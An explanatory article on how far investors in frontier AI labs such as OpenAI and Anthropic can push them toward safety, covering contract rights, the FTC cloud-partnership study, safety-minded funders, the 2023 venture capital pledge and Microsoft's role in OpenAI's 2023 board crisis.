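# Can Investors in Frontier AI Companies Press for Safety?

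## What powers does an investor in a private AI company have?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training these models costs far more than a young company can earn, so the labs turned to investors, who put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic while both were private. (Anthropic went public in November 2026.) Many people in the field, including some of those investors, believe the technology could do grave harm if people misuse it or lose control of it. Shareholders normally have some say over the companies they own. Whether investors can make a frontier lab safer depends on the rights they bargained for and on whether they would want to use them for that purpose.

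The investors fall roughly into two types. A venture investor is a fund that buys shares in private companies to sell them later at a profit. It raises its money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families and has to pay them back, usually within about ten years, so it wants the share price to rise and then a chance to sell. A strategic investor also does business with the company. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, and all three also rent computers to the labs they invested in for training and running models. A strategic investor wants the share price to rise too, but it may care more about selling computing power or getting good models for its own products.

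### The levers

An investor in a private company gets few powers automatically. Most come from the contract it signs when it invests, so two investors with equal stakes may have different rights.

The most basic powers are information rights, which require the company to send the investor accounts, budgets and similar reports. Standard information rights cover finances. An investor worried about safety would want the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and reports on incidents and security audits, and would probably have to name these in the contract. Investors can't stop anything with information alone, but they need it to use their other powers, because they can't object to a release in time if they first hear of it on launch day.

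Holders of voting shares help elect directors and approve a few major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. They do not vote on products, so they influence safety by helping to elect directors. Founders often keep enough votes to choose the directors themselves.

A board seat gives an investor more direct influence over decisions, because directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget, and can insist that the safety team report to them directly. But an investor's nominee has one vote among several and owes a legal duty to the company, not to the investor. A board observer may attend meetings and read board papers but may not vote. This gives the investor early warning of decisions and a chance to argue, though the directors can choose not to listen.

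Protective provisions are contract or charter terms that forbid a company from taking listed actions without certain investors' consent. They usually protect the investors' money, for example by requiring consent to sell the company or to create a class of shares that ranks ahead of existing ones. In principle, an investor could also require consent for the release of a model that has failed an agreed safety test, which would be the closest a contract could come to a safety veto. The investor would have to get the company to agree to this term before investing, and the two sides would have to define the test precisely enough for a court to apply.

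Investors can also pay in stages or attach conditions to their money. A fund might release half its investment at signing and the rest once an outside auditor has approved the lab's security. In practice, the conditions tend to concern business milestones or corporate form, as they did in OpenAI's later funding rounds. Investors can similarly threaten to withhold money from later rounds. Frontier labs raise money often, so investors can repeat this threat each round, but it puts pressure on a lab only if other investors are likely to stay away too.

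Only strategic investors control the supply of computing power. A lab needs vast numbers of specialised chips to train a model and more to run it for customers. A supplier could make safety testing a condition of service or hold back capacity for the next training run.

### What the cloud companies obtained

The best public evidence of which powers investors obtained is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 the commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to supply information about three partnerships, and they did so until September of that year. The staff redacted confidential passages and mostly referred to "at least one partnership", so readers often cannot tell which company held which right.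 The staff also warned that a term in one partnership might be absent from another.

The staff relied on press reports that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. They found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until giving it up in 2024. The staff said the cloud companies had used such rights to varying degrees.

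The information rights went well beyond what a venture fund would expect. At least one cloud company could see weekly revenue trends and customer counts for its partner's own service. The partnerships also gave cloud companies direct access to the specifications of the newest models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. That access puts a cloud company in a good position to judge whether a model is safe, but it may also help the company build a competing model. In internal documents quoted by the FTC staff, one cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" that would serve until its own model was competitive.

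At least one agreement also contained what the staff called parity. The developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. The purpose was plainly to stop the cloud company from falling behind. In theory, a cloud company might use such a clause to delay a risky release by being slow to host the model, although the contract may well require it to be prompt.

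The staff's list of key terms does not include a right to halt a release on safety grounds. This is weak evidence that no such right existed, because the staff were studying competition and the redactions could hide relevant terms. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a company spokesperson said that regular stakeholder meetings would, among other things, strengthen collaboration on safety and security. Investors can use such meetings to argue for safety measures, but not to require them.

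Money flowed in both directions. The staff set out these publicly reported figures:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

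Anthropic had thus promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. One cloud company said its losses would be limited anyway, because it could resell or itself use whatever it had built for the developer. An investor in that position stands to lose less from its partner's failure than the size of its investment suggests.

### An unsafe release from three positions

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in four weeks, and an investor believes the model would give real help to people planning cyberattacks. Management has heard the objection and disagrees.

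An investor with 10% of the company in non-voting shares can ask for the test results, if its contract covers them, and take its case to the chief executive. It can tell management that it will not join the next funding round. It can try to sell its shares, though private companies usually restrict sales, or speak out in public, though it has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. Shareholders can also sue directors for breach of duty, but lawsuits take months or years. None of these steps obliges the company to wait, but management will listen to an investor with a 10% stake, and more closely if the company is short of money.

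If an investor holds one of seven board seats, its nominee reads the board papers and can force a discussion, but needs three allies for a majority. If each of the other six directors independently had a one-in-five chance of agreeing, the chance of finding at least three allies would be about 10%. Directors do talk to one another, so a persuasive nominee with good evidence should do better than that. However, boards seldom approve individual products, so the nominee may first have to persuade colleagues that the release is the board's business. The nominee can best do this long before the release, by getting the board to adopt a rule that models above some level of capability need its approval.

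The investor that supplies the computers has no vote, but it could threaten to cut off a service the lab cannot do without. Doing so would harm every customer who relies on the lab's older models, give up the investor's own revenue and, unless the contract allows it, break the agreement, all over a judgement that the lab disputes. A lab with a second supplier could move part of the work. The threat is strongest where the supplier is exclusive, as Microsoft was for OpenAI from 2019. It is more believable when the supplier threatens to withhold extra capacity for the next model than when it threatens to switch off the present one.

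A supplier can also test the model and report what it finds. This may have happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's model Fable went offline amid reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* could not establish how severe the flaw was, whether it was a jailbreak at all, or what had motivated the Trump administration. If the reports were right, Amazon's technical knowledge mattered more than its shares, and it mattered because a government was involved.

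### Would investors want to press?

One reason to expect pressure is that a private lab has a few very large investors instead of many thousands of small ones. An investor with billions at stake has reason to pay for a check on the company's safety tests, while one with a tiny holding does not, because other shareholders would collect nearly all the benefit. Large investors can also speak to management privately before a decision is final, when executives can change course without embarrassment. But the large investors include the three cloud companies in the FTC study, which all develop their own AI models and may well use their private access to discuss prices and delivery dates instead of safety.

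Investors would also lose money if a model caused a disaster, since lawsuits, bans and departing customers could destroy the lab's value. This gives them a real but limited reason to press for safety. Suppose a release would raise the company's value by a fraction *g* if all goes well, but has a probability *p* of causing an accident that makes the shares worthless. An investor who cares only about the average return gains from the release whenever (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, that is, whenever *p* is less than *g*/(1 + *g*). If the release would add 20% to the company's value, the threshold is one in six, so this investor should favour it even at a 15% risk of losing everything. The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company, and the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the investor's stake.

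The most serious objection to relying on investors is that the worst harms would fall on outsiders. The best answer is that some investors hold shares across the whole economy. If an AI accident shut down banks or hospitals, a pension fund of this kind would lose money on the rest of its portfolio, so it has a financial reason to count at least part of the outside harm. Liability law could also give investors such a reason by making the lab pay its victims. But a venture fund with a narrow portfolio has much less to lose on its other holdings, and a court can't collect more from a bankrupt lab than the lab has.

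A venture fund loses money on many of its investments and depends on a few very large successes for its returns, so it has a strong reason to prefer speed in a company that might be one of them. Defenders of investor pressure reply that safety helps sales. Banks and hospitals will not buy a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, so a lab that wants their business has to fix such faults. I think this is right for faults that customers notice.

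 It does much less for a rare catastrophe, which leaves no trace in the sales figures until it happens.

Competition from other investors also limits what an investor can demand. If one fund insists on a safety veto and another offers the same money without it, the founders will probably take the second offer. This competition is less of a constraint on investors who supply computing power. At least one company in the FTC study believed that only a few players could push past the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way for developers to get enough computing power. A lab cannot replace a supplier on that scale in a month. Strategic investors, such as cloud companies, are therefore the hardest to replace, but they have strong commercial reasons to want new models on the market.

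### Two attempts to buy influence for safety's sake

Some funders have put money into frontier labs to make them safer. In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the grant would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

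Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI bought no shares, and OpenAI did not depend on it. Open Philanthropy counted OpenAI's other revenue as a point in the grant's favour, because it disliked supplying too much of any organisation's budget, but that revenue also gave Open Philanthropy less leverage. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, namely the endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

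Karnofsky had a significant place on OpenAI's board, which an early 2018 post by OpenAI lists as him and three OpenAI founders. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Defenders of the grant have since said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, while conceding that it is hard to prove what any one director changed. In July 2019, during the three years of the grant, OpenAI took Microsoft's investment and made it the exclusive cloud provider. A director may have thought that deal wise, but OpenAI's need for computing power was by then attracting a partner that could offer far more than the $30 million grant.

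Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, tried the same thing as an investor. He told Semafor that his aim was "to displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). He backed the British lab DeepMind early and sat on its board, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which ended any influence its outside shareholders had. Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He was glad that the lab focused on safety but feared that another competitor would speed up the race. He didn't take a board seat, and instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, as someone who would represent his concerns.

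By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calling for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the labs, and credited it with holding back its chatbot Claude while it dealt with safety concerns. After the crisis on OpenAI's board that November, he said of voluntary governance schemes like OpenAI's that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended".

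Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic partly by arguing that prominent AI founders can easily raise money, so venture funds would have financed the company without him. That may well be true, and it rebuts the charge that he brought a dangerous company into being. It also explains why the investment gave him so little power, since founders have little reason to obey an investor they can easily replace.

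In April 2026, the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay its powerful model Mythos. Tallinn said he had not done so directly. He explained that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He regarded the delay as the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not restrain themselves. It was the kind of restraint he had hoped his investment would encourage, but he could claim little credit for it.

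Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and biggest funder of AI safety non-profits, had a similar experience as an early investor in Anthropic and a board observer there. On the day of the listing, he said that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The couple had moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

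Tallinn now looks to governments. In December 2026, he told the BBC that the process of using AI to build more capable AI "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

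## Did the 2023 venture capital pledge on responsible AI bind anyone?

Tallinn and Moskovitz each tried to influence labs with their own money. In November 2023, several dozen venture firms made a joint pledge about how they and the AI startups they funded would behave. The pledge was not legally binding, and there is very little public evidence that it changed how the signatories invest.

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) launched the pledge, its Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors, in San Francisco on 14 November 2023, alongside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Hemant Taneja, head of the venture firm General Catalyst, had founded RIL, a non-profit, with two former executives of the payments company Stripe. Axios (2023) counted 35 investors among the signatories, while PYMNTS counted more than 40 venture firms. About 15 companies also signed. The investors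 included General Catalyst, Bain Capital Ventures, Insight Partners, IVP, Lux Capital, Mayfield, Felicis and SoftBank Investment Advisers. By February 2024, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler put the total at over 100 funds and other signatories from the technology industry.

The White House had obtained safety promises from seven large AI companies in July. Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, said at the launch event that promises from the biggest companies were not enough, according to Government Technology. Her department commented on RIL's drafts but left enforcement to the signatories.

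### What the signatories promised

RIL published a 15-page how-to guide, the protocol, with its five commitments. Sherry, in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, set out its advice to startups:

| Commitment | Advice to a startup |
|---|---|
| Secure organisational buy-in | Hold regular meetings on AI with people from every part of the business |
| Foster trust through transparency | Consider publishing a statement of intended uses and risks, and a "model card" for each new model with details of its safety tests |
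| Forecast risks and benefits | Assess the model's reliability, security, bias and training data |
| Audit and test for product safety | Test regularly, watch for errors, involve people in decisions, and limit uses beyond the stated purpose |
| Make ongoing improvements | Repeat the forecasts and tests, and tell customers and others what has changed |

According to the RIL text quoted in Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), investors promised to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage their companies to adopt the commitments, to consult the commitments during due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying shares), and to foster responsible practices. They took on no separate duty under each heading. A fund that emailed the protocol to its companies' founders and reread it before the next deal could fairly say it had kept its word, even if it then invested in a company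 that rejected all five commitments.

Six weeks earlier, Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, had described a tougher plan, in which signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits of their AI platforms and carry out any improvements. In the protocol, disclosure was only a suggestion and the startup could apparently audit itself. The October preview may have made the plan sound firmer than it was, so the difference doesn't show that the investors watered it down. Axios (2023), in *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, had reported in September that under an earlier draft, venture firms would only be asked to consider certain commitments during due diligence and encourage their companies to do the same.

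The *Overview* from Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) called the protocol an "accountability mechanism" while it was being drafted. Accounts of the launch mention no duty to report progress, no outside checker and no penalty. RIL's executive director, Gaurab Bansal, expected founders to watch whether investors kept their promises, "and vice versa", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). But a founder has little reason to complain that an investor is too relaxed about safety, and an investor that publicly criticises one of its own companies lowers the value of shares it hopes to sell.

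Investors can make such commitments firmer by writing them into contracts. Business Law Today's *Draft Model Clauses for Responsible Investing* offers wording for company charters, voting agreements, investor rights agreements and side letters (private contracts between a company and one investor). The venture firm Paladin Capital Group allows for contract terms and board oversight in its own voluntary *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*. Once a startup has signed such a clause, the investor can go to court over it.

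A joint pledge could also have eased the competition between investors that makes it hard for any one fund to insist on a safety clause. If forty funds demanded the same clause, founders would have fewer other investors to turn to, although rival investors who agree on terms may face problems under competition law. Axios pointed out that venture firms seldom control a company individually but can hold a majority together. RIL's signatories did not agree on a safety clause. Amnesty found that only two of the ten largest venture funds with investments in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) were signatories: General Catalyst and Insight Partners.

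### How far the pledge reached frontier labs

RIL wrote the commitments for early-stage startups. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, was the only frontier lab named among the signatories. It had already joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included outside security testing before release, so RIL's pledge can't have added much. Four months after RIL launched the pledge, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff.

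OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the drafting. Responsible Innovation Labs said both had endorsed the effort and were contributing to it, and listed an Anthropic policy analyst in its working group. Neither lab is among the companies named as signatories.

Some of the investors held stakes in frontier labs or acquired them later. Radical Ventures was an early backer of the Canadian lab Cohere, and General Catalyst names the French lab Mistral among the companies it works with. In September 2025, General Catalyst, Insight Partners and another signatory, General Atlantic, joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic. SoftBank had by then become one of OpenAI's largest investors. The pledge therefore nominally covered several owners of frontier labs. But the three firms in Anthropic's round were among more than a dozen investors, and nothing public suggests that any of the three made the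 RIL commitments a condition of investing.

Two of OpenAI's venture investors, Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, were members of RIL. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles non-profits, lists both as members under RIL's charter, a broader statement of values that predates the AI commitments. Neither firm appears on the published lists of the pledge's signatories, but those lists are incomplete. OpenAI's board crisis began three days after the pledge's launch and gave the lab's investors a much more direct chance to use their influence.

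### Too much, or too little?

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not". He had spent much of 2023 arguing against AI regulation. In July he compared large companies that wanted AI rules to bootleggers, who profited when sincere campaigners got alcohol banned. He accused the companies of exploiting genuine worries to shape the rules in their own favour (Confino, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, 2023). In October he published a manifesto that denounced efforts to regulate technology (Axios, *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, 2023). Its list of "enemies" included "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

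Other critics joked on X that RIL had published a list of investors to avoid. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* dismissed much of this as drama, but complained of vague definitions and a limiting approach to testing and auditing. If founders did avoid the firms on the list, funds that signed would lose deals, and would presumably lose more under a stricter pledge.

RIL had previewed the plan in October as a way to help startups. Lauren Wagner, a senior adviser, told Fortune at the time that big companies have safety teams staffed by people with PhDs, "and early-stage companies don't have that". A person close to the project said RIL had focused on startups so that AI rules would not favour the largest companies. Wagner and Bansal also argued that customers and investors would avoid a startup they could not trust.

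As long as the pledge stayed voluntary, RIL had the stronger argument against the charge of favouring incumbents, since a startup lost nothing by ignoring a free guide. Andreessen's worry makes more sense if the pledge was a first draft of legislation, as some of its supporters suggested. A Commerce Department official called such commitments "a bridge to regulation". Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said he expected the collaboration to produce regulation that protected safety while helping the technology advance, according to Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol for Thousands of AI Portfolio*. Yet Axios reported that the effort was partly a way to head off government rules, and the pledge was loose enough to be supported both by people who wanted regulation and by people who hoped to avoid it.

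Wagner's point about staff also exposes a weakness in the pledge. A startup with no safety specialists would have to do its own testing, and RIL's investors had not promised to pay for anyone to help.

### The Amnesty study

Human rights groups thought venture firms were doing far too little. For *Silicon Shadows*, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre examined the ten largest venture funds that had made at least one generative AI investment, plus two accelerators, Techstars and Y Combinator, which give very young companies small investments and training. They searched each firm's website for a public commitment to responsible technology, a published policy, checks before investing, and support for companies after investing. Each area was worth up to four points, half of them for explicit attention to human rights, for a maximum of 16.

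Nine of the twelve firms scored zero. They included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, all of which had invested in OpenAI. Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Only Techstars said that it looked for human rights problems before investing. The researchers wrote to all twelve firms in May 2023 and again in November, and none replied.

A website search shows only what firms disclose, and the researchers acknowledged that a fund may make careful checks without advertising them. They also looked beyond safety at frontier labs to privacy, discrimination and workers' rights. They wrongly described DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI built, as a company OpenAI had acquired. Still, twelve firms had two chances to describe better private practices and did not use either.

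Signatories could also score points easily. General Catalyst received one point for policy because it had signed the RIL pledge, and another for supporting its companies because it was working with RIL, although it gave no details of that support. Amnesty International recommended that investors go much further by writing a commitment to human rights into their term sheets (the documents that set out the main terms of an investment), reporting publicly on their checks on companies, and selling their shares if a company would not or could not deal with serious risks.

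### Did signatories change how they invest?

Lowenstein Sandler predicted in early 2024 that signatories would ask startups for risk forecasts, detailed testing plans and evidence of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. There is little evidence that signatories made these requests.

Radical Ventures provides the most concrete example. In *Underwriting Responsible AI*, Morris and Rosenberg released the firm's framework for judging AI startups, which scores each risk by its likelihood and severity. An investment committee can use the result to set aside money for safety tools. But the framework drew on resources the firm already used internally, and Morris and Rosenberg wanted it to guide discussion without dictating the decision. Insight Partners pays an outside adviser to check every new investment for environmental, social and governance risks, but its policy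 on such risks dates from 2015. Both firms probably signed because the pledge fitted what they were already doing.

More recent evidence concerns investors' attitudes more than contract terms. Fehlinger's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026) reported that over 90% of the venture capitalists surveyed saw major investment opportunities in AI infrastructure designed for responsible use. This shows that investors think they can make money from safety products, but not whether they would refuse to fund an unsafe company. The groups behind the survey also produced a set of tools for investors, Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*, which said that AI was moving faster than existing diligence and governance practices.

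RIL kept operating after the launch but seems to have moved on to other subjects. The MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs* grant gave it $400,000 over two years from 2023, and the Ford Foundation, which signed the pledge, approved $500,000 in March 2025 to last until December 2026. RIL has since the launch published an elections playbook for startups, advice on the 2024 US election and an essay on growth. In December 2025, its newsletter's resources page listed no report on whether signatories had kept the AI commitments.

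### The campaign against binding rules

Andreessen Horowitz did not sign the pledge, and it spent far more money and effort opposing regulation than RIL spent promoting responsible investment. In December 2023 the firm said it would start donating to political candidates. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz wrote that it would support those who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies", as quoted in Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*.

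The first big fight came in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. Many venture capitalists opposed it, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was especially forceful, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. Supporters pointed out that hardly any startup would spend $100 million on training a model. Opponents answered that startups build on large models that developers publish for free, and that the threat of liability might stop developers from publishing them. That was a serious argument about one part of the bill, but a weak reason to oppose audits of the largest labs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. By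 December, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation.

His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is one of the largest venture investors in AI, and it stayed active in politics. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million in promised funding to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic, a frontier lab, backed the opposing side with $20 million for Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

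## What did Microsoft and other investors press OpenAI to do?

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed more money to OpenAI than any outside investor had to another frontier lab, but it had no seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a person can, benefits all of humanity. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge. The directors owed their duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking the investors. They dismissed him on 17 November, but he had his job back by the night of 21 November.

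### What Microsoft had bought

Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described what Microsoft got in return when he testified in May 2026 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Microsoft built supercomputers for OpenAI and received an exclusive licence to turn its technology into products, though OpenAI could still sell its own. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected Microsoft's sales of the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Nadella said the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over OpenAI (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

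Microsoft held one veto related to safety. In the "merge and assist" clause of its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, made this clause his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had won the power to veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew, which drew on a New Yorker article about his notes. Microsoft could therefore have stopped OpenAI from keeping its promise, and it had an obvious commercial reason to want that power, since a merger might have given a competitor the technology Microsoft was paying for.

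In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion, about seven times the investment. The $92 billion target was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in under four years. GeekWire reported that Nadella confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero. The tax scholar David Schizer, a witness for Musk, compared Microsoft's target with the non-profit's. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay everyone their targets, including about $6 billion for the non-profit.

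### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left with him. Nadella had no warning, and testified that a director should have called him first, as head of OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

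By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that would take in anyone who left OpenAI, according to internal documents described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Several other investors were also pushing for Altman's return. Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures wrote that he wanted Altman back but would support him "in whatever he does next", Axios reported. OpenAI told its staff over the weekend that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or its safety practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, according to Fortune (2023).

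Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.

On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter telling the board to resign and bring Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it too, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Some investors looked into suing the board, but they would have struggled because the directors had no duty to protect the value of the investors' shares.

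The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. Nadella and Altman had exchanged messages that week about who should replace them. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, testified that the outgoing directors had formally made the appointments.

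### Why the job offer worked

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave the best evidence of how Microsoft influenced the outcome without a vote. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave. The directors could legally have refused to reinstate Altman, but they would have been left in charge of a lab with hardly any staff. Toner has some reason to stress outside pressure, since the board's handling of the dismissal drew heavy criticism. But Sutskever's testimony supports hers. He said he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

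Microsoft's computers mattered mainly because they made the job offer believable. Microsoft already had the machines and a licence to the technology, so OpenAI's researchers could have carried on similar work there fairly quickly. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher at the time that "we are below them, above them and around them". Asked about this in court, he said he had been talking about the technology, which would not have disappeared if OpenAI had collapsed. Microsoft was also paying much of its $10 billion in instalments of cloud computing and could have slowed them, but the reported testimony does not include any threat to cut off OpenAI's supply.

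Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A sale at that price was unlikely to go ahead without Altman and most of the staff, so employees had a strong financial reason to want him back, which helps explain why so many signed the letter. They had much less reason to carry out their threat to leave, since that would have wrecked the sale too, but Microsoft's offer helps explain why the directors took the letter seriously.

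Microsoft probably made an existing revolt faster and stronger, but the revolt might have succeeded without Microsoft. Altman could have raised money for a new company within days, and rival labs were keen to hire. Nadella told the jury that he had made the offer partly to stop Altman and his colleagues from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's company, xAI.

An investor would find it hard to use job offers to press for safety. Microsoft's offer worked because OpenAI's staff already wanted what Microsoft wanted. If an investor asked a lab to delay a model that its employees were eager to release, offering them jobs elsewhere would achieve nothing.

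### Rescue or override?

Microsoft's defenders can say that it protected customers and staff from the board's unexplained decision to fire Altman. Businesses were relying on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Nadella testified that he could not get the directors to explain clearly what Altman had done. He suspected jealousy or poor communication and called the affair "amateur city". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi, also argues that the firing was not about AI safety.

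The review is weaker evidence than it sounds because outsiders cannot check how the investigators reached their finding. It did not produce a written report, according to Tech Brew. Trust is also hard to separate from safety in this case, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, even if they have no objection to any particular product. Sutskever had prepared a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. Some of the disputed statements concerned safety reviews. Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's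 newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.

The board was also the only body inside OpenAI that could overrule Altman, and Microsoft helped his side defeat it. Musk's lawyers accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a coup, but the evidence does not support that charge, since Nadella learned of the dismissal late and was improvising. Microsoft then had great influence over the choice of a new board, and it could have asked for directors with experience in AI safety, or for a full inquiry before Altman returned. Nadella said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". His objections to Greene and Gordon concerned competition. Microsoft's first moves look like a reasonable response to an emergency, but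 when it had a chance to shape OpenAI's oversight, it looked after its own business.

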